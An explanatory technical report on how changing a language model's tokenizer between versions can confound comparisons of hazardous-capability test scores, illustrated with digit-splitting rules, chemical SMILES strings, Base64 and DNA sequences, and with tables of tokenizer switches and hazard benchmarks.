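# Tokenizer changes between model versions and the tracking of hazardous capability

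## What is a tokenizer, and how could changing it move a hazard score?

A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token can be a single byte, a few letters, a punctuation mark with a space in front of it, or a whole word. A tokenizer's vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can use. A developer can keep one tokenizer through several versions of a model or replace it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, Meta with Llama 3 and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.7.

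Changing the tokenizer matters for AI safety because evaluators track dangerous capability by comparing test scores across model versions. Some test items contain chemical formulas, gene sequences, code or long numbers, and a new tokenizer may split those strings in different places. The score can then rise or fall even if the model's knowledge of weapons or hacking has not changed. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of this effect on a test of dangerous capability, so the evidence has to come from related work, such as studies of arithmetic and chemical notation.

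### From text to numbers

A tokenizer converts text into the sequence of numbers that a language model receives, according to *tiktoken*, OpenAI's guide to its open-source tokenizer library. The numbers can be converted back into the original text without loss, and each one, called a token, covers about four bytes on average. In an example from OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k, turns "tiktoken is great!" into 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212, 0. The first three numbers stand for `t`, `ikt` and `oken`. GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k, also produces six tokens but divides the same word into `t`, `ik` and `token`. The way a tokenizer divides a string is called its split, and two splits can differ even when the token counts are the same.

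Each number then picks out one row in a table of vectors, the embedding table, and the model computes with those vectors. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with the word "dogs". If the tokenizer cuts it into `dog` and `s`, the model can reuse what it has learned about `dog`, but it has to combine that with the plural ending. If "dogs" is one token, a single vector has to represent both the meaning of "dog" and the plural.

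The numbers are arbitrary labels. A plus sign with a space before it is number 1343 in GPT-3's tokenizer, 489 in cl100k and 659 in o200k. A developer therefore cannot replace a finished model's tokenizer and expect the model to work, because the rows of the table would no longer match the text. Changing the tokenizer comes with new training, which is a large part of why the effect of the change is hard to isolate.

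### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation models of the time had fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not handle words outside them. Byte-pair encoding builds words from smaller pieces, so a limited vocabulary can cover any number of words.

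The procedure starts with single characters, counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats. For example, an invented corpus might contain "tan" five times, "tank" three times and "ant" four times.

| Step | Most frequent pair | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | `t a n`, `t a n k`, `a n t` |
| 1 | `a` + `n`, 12 times | `t an`, `t an k`, `an t` |
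| 2 | `t` + `an`, 8 times | `tan`, `tan k`, `an t` |
| 3 | `an` + `t`, 4 times | `tan`, `tan k`, `ant` |

The vocabulary began with four characters, and the three merges each added a token, for a total of seven entries. To split a new string, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. The string "tant", which the corpus does not contain, first becomes `t an t` and then `tan t`.

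If "ant" had occurred ten times instead of four, the first merge would still be `an`, but the second would be `ant` and the third `tan`. The vocabulary would have the same seven entries, but "tant" would be split as `t ant`. A different mix of training text can therefore change how a word is split without changing the list of tokens.

Real tokenizers do this tens of thousands of times, usually on bytes, so that no character is unknown. The choice of algorithm also affects how text is split. Unigram-LM, the main alternative, starts with a large pool of candidate pieces and discards the least useful. Heidenreich (2026), in *Where to cut, how deep*, trained both methods on the same collections of molecules, starting from the same 165 basic tokens. Across 22 matched comparisons, the two methods shared at most 16.1% of all the pieces that either had learned, and Unigram-LM cut unseen molecules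 into 29 to 41% more tokens. Heidenreich trained no language models, so the study doesn't show whether these differences affect test scores.

### Pre-splitting rules

Before merging, most tokenizers split the text into rough pieces using a handwritten rule, and no merge may cross from one piece into the next. So in most of them "New York" cannot be a single token, however common it is. Heidenreich, reviewing earlier studies of ordinary language, ranks these boundaries as a bigger influence on the result than vocabulary size or training text.

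The rules for splitting digits, spaces and punctuation differ considerably between tokenizers. A copy of OpenAI's source file hosted by Glama contains the exact patterns. GPT-3's pattern keeps a run of digits of any length together and can include a space before it. The cl100k and o200k patterns limit each run to three digits and don't include the space. This is why, in OpenAI's examples, "2 + 2 = 4" takes five tokens in GPT-3's tokenizer and seven in the two newer ones, where the spaces before the second 2 and the 4 are separate tokens. The o200k pattern also starts a new piece when a capital follows a lower-case letter. It therefore splits `BrC`, a bromine and a carbon atom in chemical notation, after the `r`, while cl100k may keep it as one token.

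*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) compares how several model families tokenize long numbers. GPT-3 relied on byte-pair encoding alone, which gave erratic results, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. Llama 1 and 2, PaLM and Mistral gave every digit its own token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so GPT-4 receives 8302080 as `830 208 0`. If the number is written with commas, as 8,302,080, the digit groups become `8`, `302` and `080`, which line up with millions, thousands and units.

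GPT-4 does not receive the individual digits in either version. It receives a label for `830` and must have learned that the label stands for an eight, a three and a zero. The version without commas adds a difficulty because the value of `830` depends on how many digits follow it. Here it means 8.3 million, but with one more digit after it, it would mean 83 million. Llama 2 receives each digit separately but has to keep seven items in order.

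### One molecule, two splits

Chemical notation raises the same problem in a less familiar form. SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule's structure as one line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, an equals sign for a double bond, brackets for a side branch, and a repeated digit for the two atoms that join up to close a ring. Caffeine's string, a test case in *Natural Language Processing Models That Automate Programming Will Transform Chemistry Research* (2021), is:

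`CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C`

A chemist could cut such a string sensibly in more than one way. For a similar fragment *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) lists single characters, pairs of atoms and bonds, and chemically meaningful groups. Even single characters have a catch, which *Chem42* (2025) points out: they break `Br`, bromine, into `B` and `r`, and `B` alone is boron. General-purpose tokenizers follow no chemical principle at all. GPT-3's pre-splitting rule divides caffeine into 24 pieces:

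`CN 1 C = NC 2 = C 1 C (= O ) N ( C (= O ) N 2 C ) C`

The rule for cl100k lets one punctuation mark attach to the letters after it, and yields 18:

`CN 1 C =NC 2 =C 1 C (= O )N (C (= O )N 2 C )C`

For this molecule, o200k's rule gives the same 18 pieces. Each piece is the longest a token can be at that point. The tokenizer may split `)N` further if its vocabulary has no token for it, but it can never join `)N` to a neighbouring piece.

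Caffeine has four nitrogen atoms, and a test question might ask a model to count them. Under GPT-3's rule, two of the four `N`s always stand alone. Under the newer rule, each `N` shares a piece with another character, so a model may receive four labels, none of which is the label for nitrogen. It can still answer correctly if it has learned in training what `)N` and `=NC` contain. But although the chemistry has not changed, the question now tests a slightly different skill.

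### Why evaluators compare versions

A hazard test evaluates whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology, chemistry or cyber attacks. A single score on such a test is hard to interpret, so evaluators compare it with the previous version's score. Whether a score of 60% on a set of virology questions is alarming depends largely on whether the previous version scored 30% or 58%.

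The comparison shows the trend. It also helps people decide whether to start a trial with human experts. These trials are slow and expensive, so a jump in a cheap automated score is a reason to start one, and a flat score is a reason to wait. People also extrapolate from a series of scores to estimate when models will reach a level that calls for stronger safeguards. All three uses assume that the earlier and later scores measure the same thing.

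A tokenizer switch threatens that assumption because it is a confound, meaning something that changes together with the quantity of interest and can change the result by itself. Altıntaş and colleagues, who study the effects of tokenizers, warn against comparing Qwen 3 with Llama 3 for that purpose because the two models also differ in training data, training length and architecture. An evaluator measuring dangerous knowledge has the same problem, except that the tokenizer is now one of the confounds.

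### Taking a score change apart

One can write the change between two versions as a sum:

*observed change = growth + split effect + conditions effect + noise*

Growth is the gain in knowledge and skill that the new version would have shown if the developer had kept the old tokenizer. The split effect is the change in score that the new tokenizer causes when test conditions stay fixed. The conditions effect is the change in score caused by differences in how the evaluator runs and scores the test. Noise is random variation from using a finite set of questions and sampling the model's answers, and it is usually large enough to matter. With 200 questions and scores near 50%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about five percentage points.

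Only the left-hand side is observable. Growth is defined using the new version trained with the old tokenizer, a model that usually does not exist.

The sum is also too simple because growth and the split effect can interact. Suppose a model must both know a fact and read a chemical string correctly to get an item right. The old version knows the fact in 50% of cases and reads the string correctly in 60%, so it scores 30% if the two are independent. Under the same assumption, the new version knows the fact in 70% of cases and reads the string correctly in 80%, so it scores 56%. Better knowledge alone would have added 12 of the 26 points gained, and better reading alone would have added 10. The remaining four points come from both improving together, and there is no natural way to assign them to either.

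A tokenizer change can also hide a real gain in knowledge. In another invented example, knowledge rises from 50 to 70% as before, but the new tokenizer lowers correct reading from 80 to 60%, so the score only moves from 40 to 42%. An evaluator would see almost no change and might put off further testing, although the model has learned a good deal. Missing a real gain is worse for safety than being misled by an inflated score, and it gets less attention.

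### Three routes from tokenizer to score

A new tokenizer can move a hazard score by changing what the model learns in training, how it reads a test item, or how the evaluator runs and scores the test. The first two make up the split effect. The third is part of the conditions effect, which also includes changes unrelated to tokens, such as a new prompt or better tools.

A tokenizer can affect how much a model learns during training. The vocabulary determines which strings get their own vector, and a token that rarely occurs in the training text ends up with a poorly trained one. Heidenreich therefore checks whether at least 95% of the learned tokens occur at least 100 times. The tokenizer of T5, an older Google model, cannot represent curly braces at all, and Altıntaş and colleagues note that this makes T5 models a poor fit for many programming languages. The tokenizer also affects how much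 text a model trains on, because developers commonly fix the length of training in tokens. In experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues, 100 billion tokens came to about 100 gigabytes of text with one tokenizer and 471 with another.

The reading route operates during the test itself. Two models might have learned the same chemistry equally well, but one could still do worse on an item because its tokenizer merges the symbols for nitrogen atoms into larger tokens. Rewriting the item, for instance by adding commas to a number, can change how it is split into tokens without changing the model. Items in ordinary prose should be affected less, since common words tend to be single tokens in any large vocabulary. Evaluators can look for this uneven effect across items. Psychometricians use the term differential item functioning when an item favours one of two equally able groups.

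Through the testing route, a new tokenizer can change a score even if the models' abilities are the same. Evaluators often set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may use on a task, and developers also use tokens to measure the length of text a model can process. A new tokenizer changes how much text fits within these limits. OpenAI's examples show changes in both directions. One short office conversation takes 129 tokens for GPT-4 and 124 for GPT-4o, and a Japanese birthday greeting shrank from 14 tokens under GPT-3's tokenizer to eight under o200k, while the sum "2 + 2 = 4" grew from five to seven. The same token budget can therefore allow more text than before on some kinds of test items and less on others.

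## Which developers changed tokenizers, and what else changed at the same time?

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each replaced a tokenizer more than once. OpenAI and Meta published theirs, so anyone can check how the old and new versions split a given test item. Anthropic's tokenizers are not public, so outsiders have to work from token counts. Every switch came with other changes to the model, some of which affect hazard scores directly.

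| Date | Last old and first new model | Vocabulary | Most digits in one token | Other changes in the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3 to Codex | 50,257 to 50,281 | no limit in either | extra training on code |
| March 2023 | text-davinci-003 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 50,281 to about 100,000 | no limit to 3 | chat format; GPT-4 also had a new base model |
| April 2024 | Llama 2 to Llama 3 | 32,000 to 128,000 | 1 to 3 | over seven times as many training tokens, more code, longer inputs |
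| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o | about 100,000 to about 200,000 | 3 in both | one model trained on text, images and audio |
| April 2025 | Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | 128,000 to about 200,000 | 3 in both | new architecture, training on images |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | not public | not public | reduced cyber capability, blocking of cyber requests, more thinking, sharper vision |
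| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | not public | not public | thinking on by default, new cyber safeguards |

The figures for OpenAI's tokenizers come from the source file that Glama hosts. The Llama 3 figures come from Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an independent rewrite of OpenAI's library that adds tokenizers from other developers.

The first switch was a small one, in which OpenAI kept GPT-3's pre-splitting rule for Codex, its early model for writing code, and added 24 vocabulary entries. According to OpenAI, the two tokenizers usually give the same tokens on text other than code, so any effect of the switch should appear almost entirely in code items. But OpenAI had also trained Codex on a large amount of code, which would raise scores on the same items. Comparing code items with prose items, often a useful check for a tokenizer effect, would therefore not have separated the two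 causes.

### Digit rules

Like GPT-4, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 allow at most three digits per token. Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 give every digit its own token, as Llama 2 does. According to Docs.rs, Qwen's tokenizer otherwise uses the same pre-splitting rule as GPT-4's.

o200k kept cl100k's rule for splitting digits, so GPT-4 and GPT-4o receive 8302080 as the same three groups, provided both vocabularies have a token for each group. There is little reason to expect this switch to have changed scores on items with long numbers. If GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 at calculating quantities for a chemical synthesis, for example, the tokenizer was probably not the cause.

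Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, a seven-digit number went from seven tokens to three, so the model could no longer read its digits directly. The change also affected how the model receives chemical notation. In SMILES, two digits in a row usually label two separate rings, so `C12` describes a carbon atom where ring 1 and ring 2 both open or close, not the number twelve. Llama 2 always receives the 1 and the 2 separately, but Llama 3 can receive a single token for `12`, the same one it receives in "12 grams", and has to learn from context that it means something else in a molecule.

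Experiments are needed to determine whether grouping digits helps or hurts. The digit rules only show what to test: numbers and ring labels for the changes from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and other notation for the change from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

Mistral's handling of numbers is harder to determine. Singh and Strouse report that its earlier models tokenize each digit separately. The Docs.rs library gives the newer tokenizer, Tekken, a limit of three digits per token, but it does so by reusing GPT-4's entire pattern. The library also lists Codex's tokenizer at the same size as GPT-3's, although OpenAI's own file has the 24 extra entries. The library is therefore not reliable enough to use for Mistral without checking Mistral's own files.

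### What GPT-4o's tokenizer did change

Besides doubling the vocabulary, OpenAI changed how letters and punctuation group together. The new rule that splits `BrC` before its second capital also cuts up longer strings of mixed case, such as Base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Attackers often use it to disguise commands. The phrase "hello world" in Base64 is `aGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=`. The rule for cl100k divides it into six pieces:

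`aGVsbG 8 gd 29 ybGQ =`

The rule for o200k divides it into nine:

`a GVsb G 8 gd 29 yb GQ =`

Each tokenizer may split these pieces further, but neither can join them. GPT-4o therefore never receives `aGVsbG` as one token, no matter how often the string appeared in training. As a result, test items that involve decoding a suspicious command could become easier or harder, while those that involve multiplying two long numbers should not be affected.

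A smaller difference concerns code comments. If a line of C or JavaScript ends in a semicolon and the next line starts with a `//` comment, o200k can put the semicolon, the line break and the slashes into one token, while cl100k always splits before the slashes. o200k may also keep an English contraction such as `don't` whole, whereas cl100k separates `don` from `'t`.

An average score does not show any of this. An evaluator with a test of 200 cyber questions would need to know how many contain mixed-case strings before deciding whether the tokenizer switch could explain, say, a four-point change.

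### Token counts for Claude

Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7. It said in its announcement of the model that the same input can take roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that Opus 4.7's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, took 1.46 times as many tokens with Opus 4.7 as with Opus 4.6. As far as he could tell, this was the first time a Claude model had changed tokenizer.

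Anthropic switched tokenizers a second time with Claude Sonnet 5, which it says increases token counts by about 30%. Willison's *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) compares three models on four longer documents. The table combines his two sets of counts. The old count is from Opus 4.6 for the system prompt and the PDF, and from Sonnet 4.6 for the rest.

| Text | Old tokenizer | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 5 | Increase with Opus 4.7 |
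|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 5,039 | 7,335 | | 1.46× |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, English | 2,356 | 3,347 | 3,341 | 1.42× |
| The same, Spanish | 3,572 | 4,753 | 4,747 | 1.33× |
| A Python file of 4,279 lines | 44,014 | 56,118 | 56,113 | 1.28× |
| A 30-page PDF, mostly text | 56,482 | 60,934 | | 1.08× |
| The Declaration, simplified Chinese | 3,334 | 3,366 | 3,360 | 1.01× |

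The token counts for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 differ by five or six on every document, whether it has 3,000 tokens or 56,000. If the models had different tokenizers, the gap should grow with the length of the text. A few fixed tokens added to each message would explain the constant gap better, so the two models very probably share a tokenizer.

The increase is larger for English prose than for Python, which is surprising because one would expect a tokenizer change to affect notation more. The new tokenizer splits the English text of the Declaration in nearly a thousand more places than the old one did. Many of these splits must fall inside words, or between a word and its space, where the old tokenizer made none. An evaluator therefore can't assume that plain-language items are tokenized the same way for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The extra splits may not harm a model trained on them, but that needs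 separate evidence.

The reason for the change is hard to infer from the token counts. A uniformly smaller vocabulary seems unlikely, since Chinese would then need more tokens too. Anthropic may have tightened the pre-splitting rule for the Latin alphabet or given English fewer vocabulary entries, and either change would fit the counts.

Token counts also don't show how the text is split. Willison noted in April 2024 that Anthropic had not published a tokenizer, and his 2026 figures come from a counting service that returns only a total. Repeated queries to the service can reveal more. If adding `CC` to a text adds one token, `CC` may well be in the vocabulary. But if `CCO`, the SMILES string for ethanol, takes two tokens, and both `CC` and `CO` are in the vocabulary, the total doesn't show whether the model receives `CC O` or `C CO`. A string as long as caffeine's has many more possible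 splits with the same total.

The higher counts also mean that less text fits into a given token budget.

### Other changes in the same releases

Developers rarely have a reason to change a tokenizer by itself, because the change requires new training. They are more likely to change it when they train a new base model, which is the model produced by the first and longest stage of training, on general text. They usually introduce more data, better filters and a revised architecture at the same time. They also have to repeat post-training, the stage that teaches a base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

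Llama 3 is the clearest documented case. Meta expanded the tokenizer's vocabulary from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 128,000 in Llama 3. It also increased the training data from about two trillion tokens to more than 15 trillion, with four times as much code, and doubled the length of text the model could take in from about 4,000 tokens to about 8,000. The training text grew by more than the token totals suggest, because a token from the larger vocabulary covers more text on average.

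Suppose Llama 3 scores ten points higher than Llama 2 on questions about toxic molecules written in SMILES. Longer tokens for common groups of atoms might have helped, but Llama 3 was also trained on far more text, presumably including more chemistry. Either explanation could account for all ten points. Isolating the tokenizer's effect would require a third model trained on Llama 3's data with Llama 2's tokenizer, which Meta has not released.

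Opus 4.7 is an even harder case for tracking cyber capability. Anthropic says it experimented during training with selectively reducing the model's cyber capabilities. It also released the model with safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests. A cyber score could fall between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 because the model is less capable, because a safeguard blocked its answers, or because the new tokenizer splits code and encoded strings less favourably. An unchanged score is no easier to interpret, since better general coding could have offset any of these effects.

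Some of the other changes affect every kind of test. Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally, and Anthropic warns that prompts written for earlier models can produce unexpected results. The model also thinks longer at higher effort settings and accepts images with more than three times as many pixels. Willison measured a threefold increase in tokens for a large screenshot, then traced all of it to the higher resolution. A small image took 314 tokens with Opus 4.7 and 310 with Opus 4.6. A higher token count on a test with diagrams is therefore not evidence of a tokenizer effect.

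An evaluator can't fully restore the old set-up either. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 states that Opus 4.7 and later models reject a fixed thinking budget in tokens and any non-default temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer. A laboratory that ran Opus 4.6 at temperature 0, or with a fixed budget of 10,000 thinking tokens, can't test Opus 4.7 with the same settings.

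Several other things also changed along with the tokenizer between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. For example, Sonnet 5 thinks before answering by default, while Sonnet 4.6 does so only if a user asks. Anthropic's migration guide for Sonnet 5 lists the new tokenizer among these changes, in a single sentence. In the guide for Opus 5, Anthropic says the Opus 4.7 tokenizer contributes to better performance on a wide range of tasks, but gives no figure for how much.

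Comparing several switches doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect. Developers release a new version because it does better than the last one on the tests they care about, so scores will tend to rise at a switch even if tokenizers have no effect. An average over all seven rows of the table would mostly measure general progress.

### Versions that share a tokenizer

Developers often keep the same tokenizer when they train a new model. A score difference between the old and new versions then can't come from a tokenizer change, so these same-tokenizer pairs are useful as controls.

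Most of the evidence on Claude comes from Anthropic. Later Opus models up to Opus 5 use the Opus 4.7 tokenizer, and Sonnet 5.5 uses Sonnet 5's, according to the *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model with stronger cyber capabilities, uses the same tokenizer as Mythos Preview and Fable 5, according to its *migration guide*. Fable 5.1 also uses that tokenizer, according to its own *migration guide*.

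It is unclear from these guides whether the Mythos and Fable models share a tokenizer with the Opus models. Willison's *358 posts tagged “anthropic”* dates Mythos Preview to 7 April 2026, before Opus 4.7 on 16 April. An obvious comparison for cyber risk, between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, therefore may or may not involve a change of tokenizer.

A copy of OpenAI's model list on GeneNetwork's code server gives o200k as the tokenizer for both GPT-4o and o1. Third-party code on Docs.rs also maps o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to o200k. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use o200k's merges and pre-splitting rule, with extra markers for the chat format, so ordinary text splits the same way.

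The evidence that the newest OpenAI models share a tokenizer is indirect. Willison's *15 posts tagged “tokenization”* reports an experiment by William Liu, who ran 31 texts through seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6. All seven gave the same count on every text, 44,794 tokens in total. OpenAI had not confirmed that the tokenizer was the same.

Two tokenizers can split a text differently and still produce the same number of tokens. In OpenAI's own examples, "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes six tokens in both cl100k and o200k, although one cuts `establish ment` and the other `est ablishment`. But such ties are coincidences, and 31 in a row would be very unlikely with two different tokenizers unless the texts were extremely short. These texts average more than 1,400 tokens, so a shared tokenizer is by far the best explanation.

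| Developer | Versions that share a tokenizer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, with the same tokenizer as GPT-4o | third-party code |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 | equal token counts |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic |
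| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
| Meta | Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | third-party code |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 | third-party code |
| DeepSeek | V3, R1 | third-party code |

Claude models before Opus 4.7 probably also belong in the table, if Willison is right that Opus 4.7 was the first to change tokenizers. Anthropic's *Migration guides* list the newer models Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and an evaluator should check each one before using it in a pair. There seems to be no comparable confirmation for the current versions of Google's Gemini or for Muse, Meta's successor to Llama.

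A shared tokenizer rules out only one explanation for a score change. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 use the same tokenizer, but thinking is on by default only in Opus 5. An evaluator who sends both models the same request without specifying a thinking mode is therefore comparing Opus 5 with thinking to Opus 4.8 without it.

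## Which hazard-test items depend on notation?

Switching tokenizers is most likely to change the result on items that require the model to work with strings the two tokenizers split differently. Such items are notation-heavy, meaning that solving them depends on reading or writing chemical formulas, gene sequences, code, hexadecimal or long numbers. Plain-language items need only ordinary prose. No one seems to have published a count of notation-heavy items for any of the main hazard tests, so the shares below are estimates based on the tests' own categories.

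### What the tests ask

| Test | Typical item | Scoring | Notation-heavy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | four-option question on risky biology | correct letter | no count, probably small |
| WMDP, chemistry | four-option question on chemical weapons and explosives | correct letter | no count; 19% concern synthesis |
| WMDP, cyber | four-option question, often about code or network data | correct letter | about half |
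| LAB-Bench, SeqQA | question about a DNA or protein sequence | correct letter | no count, probably nearly all |
| LABBench2 | biology research task, of which 22% concern sequences | free answer, checked by a program for sequences | about 22% |
| ProtocolQA, BioLP-Bench | laboratory procedure with a mistake in it | correct letter, or free answer that a model grades | no count, probably small |
| Virology Capabilities Test | failed virology experiment, often with an image | all correct options | no count, probably small |
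| Cybench | hacking challenge with files and often a server | secret string found | no count, probably nearly all |

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) covers knowledge close to weapons knowledge but leaves out the most sensitive parts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions and scores a model by which of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability as the next token. The model never has to write a formula or a line of code, so a tokenizer can only affect how it processes the question.

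The cyber part of WMDP has 2,225 questions. Of these, 410 concern assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions), 380 concern functions in source code and 300 concern network packets, together 49% of the total. Another 365 in a mixed category may also contain code. In the chemistry part, 78 of 412 questions (19%) concern synthesis, but these can name compounds in words, so the share that relies heavily on notation could be much lower.

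These shares limit how much a new tokenizer can change the total score. Suppose it changes accuracy by ten points on notation-heavy items and has no effect elsewhere. The cyber score would change by about five points, and the chemistry score by about two if all the synthesis questions, and no others, used notation. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points for WMDP's cyber part and ±4.5 for its chemistry part. The chemistry effect would be too small to distinguish from noise, although it might be large on the few items affected.

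LAB-Bench tests practical skills in biology research. Developers use it as an indicator of what a model could contribute in a laboratory, although it isn't a weapons test. Its SeqQA part has 15 kinds of multiple-choice question on routine sequence work, such as planning a PCR, a reaction that copies the stretch of DNA between two short primers.

The successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), drops the multiple-choice format. A biologist wrote templates for 20 kinds of sequence task, and the team expanded each into 20 variants. These 400 tasks and another 14 on assembling DNA make up 414 of the benchmark's 1,912 tasks. If a task asks for primers, a program simulates the PCR with the model's answer and checks the product. The model now has to write a sequence as well as read one, and a single wrong letter can make the answer fail.

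Protocol-troubleshooting tests use much less notation. In ProtocolQA's 82 questions, the model must say how to repair a published procedure that has a step changed or missing. In BioLP-Bench, it must find the mistake in a protocol and describe it in its own words. A typical mistake in LABBench2's protocol test is a wrong incubation temperature, and a number like 37 is too short for the way a tokenizer splits it to matter much. Meta's protocol test includes items on "sequence prediction", but this presumably refers to the order of laboratory steps.

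The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Many of the questions include an image, but Meta runs only the 101 that are text-only. SecureBio, one of the test's developers, has similar tests on molecular biology and on human pathogens. All three cover practical laboratory knowledge, which is mostly expressed in prose.

In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to break into a system or decode a file to obtain a secret string, the flag. Cybench has 40 such tasks in cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and a mixed category. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2025 risk report, gives the model a Linux shell and a Python interpreter and measures the share of tasks in which it submits the right flag. Meta also uses ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box and counts the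 intermediate steps completed. A cyber range applies the same idea to a simulated network. Nearly all of these tasks involve code, addresses or encoded data, but the model can usually use a program to process them.

### Molecules

Aspirin has nine carbon atoms. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* lists its systematic name and two valid SMILES strings, which cl100k, o200k and Llama 3 all pre-split in the same way:

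| Aspirin written as | Pieces |
|---|---|
| `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O` | `CC (= O )OC 1 =CC =CC =C 1 C (= O )O` |
| `O=C(O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O` | `O =C (O )c 1 ccccc 1 OC (C )= O` |
| `2-acetyloxybenzoic acid` | `2`, `-acetyloxybenzoic`, ` acid` |

A token can't be longer than a piece, but the vocabulary may divide a piece into several tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer doesn't use this pre-splitting rule. It splits numbers into single digits, but otherwise its vocabulary mostly determines the split.

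To count the carbon atoms in the first string, a model has to know how many each piece contains and add 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1. In the second string, five of the nine carbons are in `ccccc`. If that is a single token, the model must have learned that it stands for five carbons, but if it is five separate tokens, the model could count them directly. A test writer can therefore make counting easier or harder by choosing between the two valid strings.

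To locate a part of the molecule, a model has to match the two `1`s in each string to see which atoms close the ring. In aspirin, each digit is its own token under all four tokenizers, so switching tokenizers should make little difference here. The distance between the digits is a difficulty of SMILES itself, which can put bonded atoms far apart in the string.

Larger tokens can also help. Heidenreich shows how two tokenizers built for chemistry split nicotine and serotonin. Byte-pair encoding produces a few large tokens that span whole rings and chains, while Unigram-LM stays close to single atoms and uses five more tokens for nicotine and seven more for serotonin. A ring that is always one token could make a familiar structure easier to recognise but its atoms harder to count, so the same split can help with a question about the type of compound and hinder one about its formula.

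If the answer is a SMILES string, the model also has to write it correctly. A missing bracket or ring digit can leave a string that doesn't describe any molecule. Items that ask for a letter or a compound's common name don't have this risk.

### Gene and protein sequences

A DNA sequence in capitals is one unbroken run of letters, so the pre-splitting rules leave it whole and the vocabulary determines every cut. The invented sequence below starts with the usual start signal, ATG, and ends with a stop signal, TAA. It also contains GAATTC, the site where a common laboratory enzyme cuts DNA. The layout alone can change how the sequence is split:

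| Layout | Pieces under cl100k and Llama 3 | Pieces under o200k |
|---|---|---|
| One run | `ATGGCATTCGAATTCTAA` | the same |
| Groups of ten | `ATGGCATTCG`, ` AATTCTAA` | the same |
| Groups of three | `ATG`, ` GCA`, ` TTC`, ` GAA`, ` TTC`, ` TAA` | the same |
| Site in capitals | `atggcattcGAATTCtaa` | `atggcattc`, `GAATTCtaa` |

Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and each group of three specifies an amino acid or a stop. Writing the sequence with a space between these groups keeps every token within one group, which should help a model translate it into a protein. But the spacing also splits the enzyme's site, GAATTC, into `GAA` and ` TTC`, so a model looking for the site must recognise it across a space. Groups of ten, a common layout in sequence databases, split the site after its first letter.

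Without spaces, the split of a site can depend on the letters around it. Suppose a tokenizer has learned three merges in this order: `T`+`G`, `A`+`T`, `G`+`A`. It splits the site differently in two places:

`CGAATTC` becomes `C GA AT T C`

`TGAATTC` becomes `TG A AT T C`

In the second case, the first letter of the site has merged with the letter before it, so a model searching for GAATTC has to recognise both versions. Merges can also make sequences awkward to compare. With these merges, GAATTC takes four tokens, `GA AT T C`, and a mutated version, GAGTTC, takes five, `GA G T T C`. Their tokens don't line up, even though the sequences differ in only one letter.

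Longer tokens make copying easier, by contrast, because a model can copy a token without knowing which letters it contains, and fewer tokens mean fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model copies each token correctly with a probability of 99.99%. It would copy a sequence of 3,000 letters without error 74% of the time with one letter per token, and 90% of the time with three.

Protein sequences, which use an alphabet of 20 letters, raise the same problems. For example, PEPTIDE is a valid sequence of seven amino acids, but a general-purpose tokenizer may well split it as it would the word in English text.

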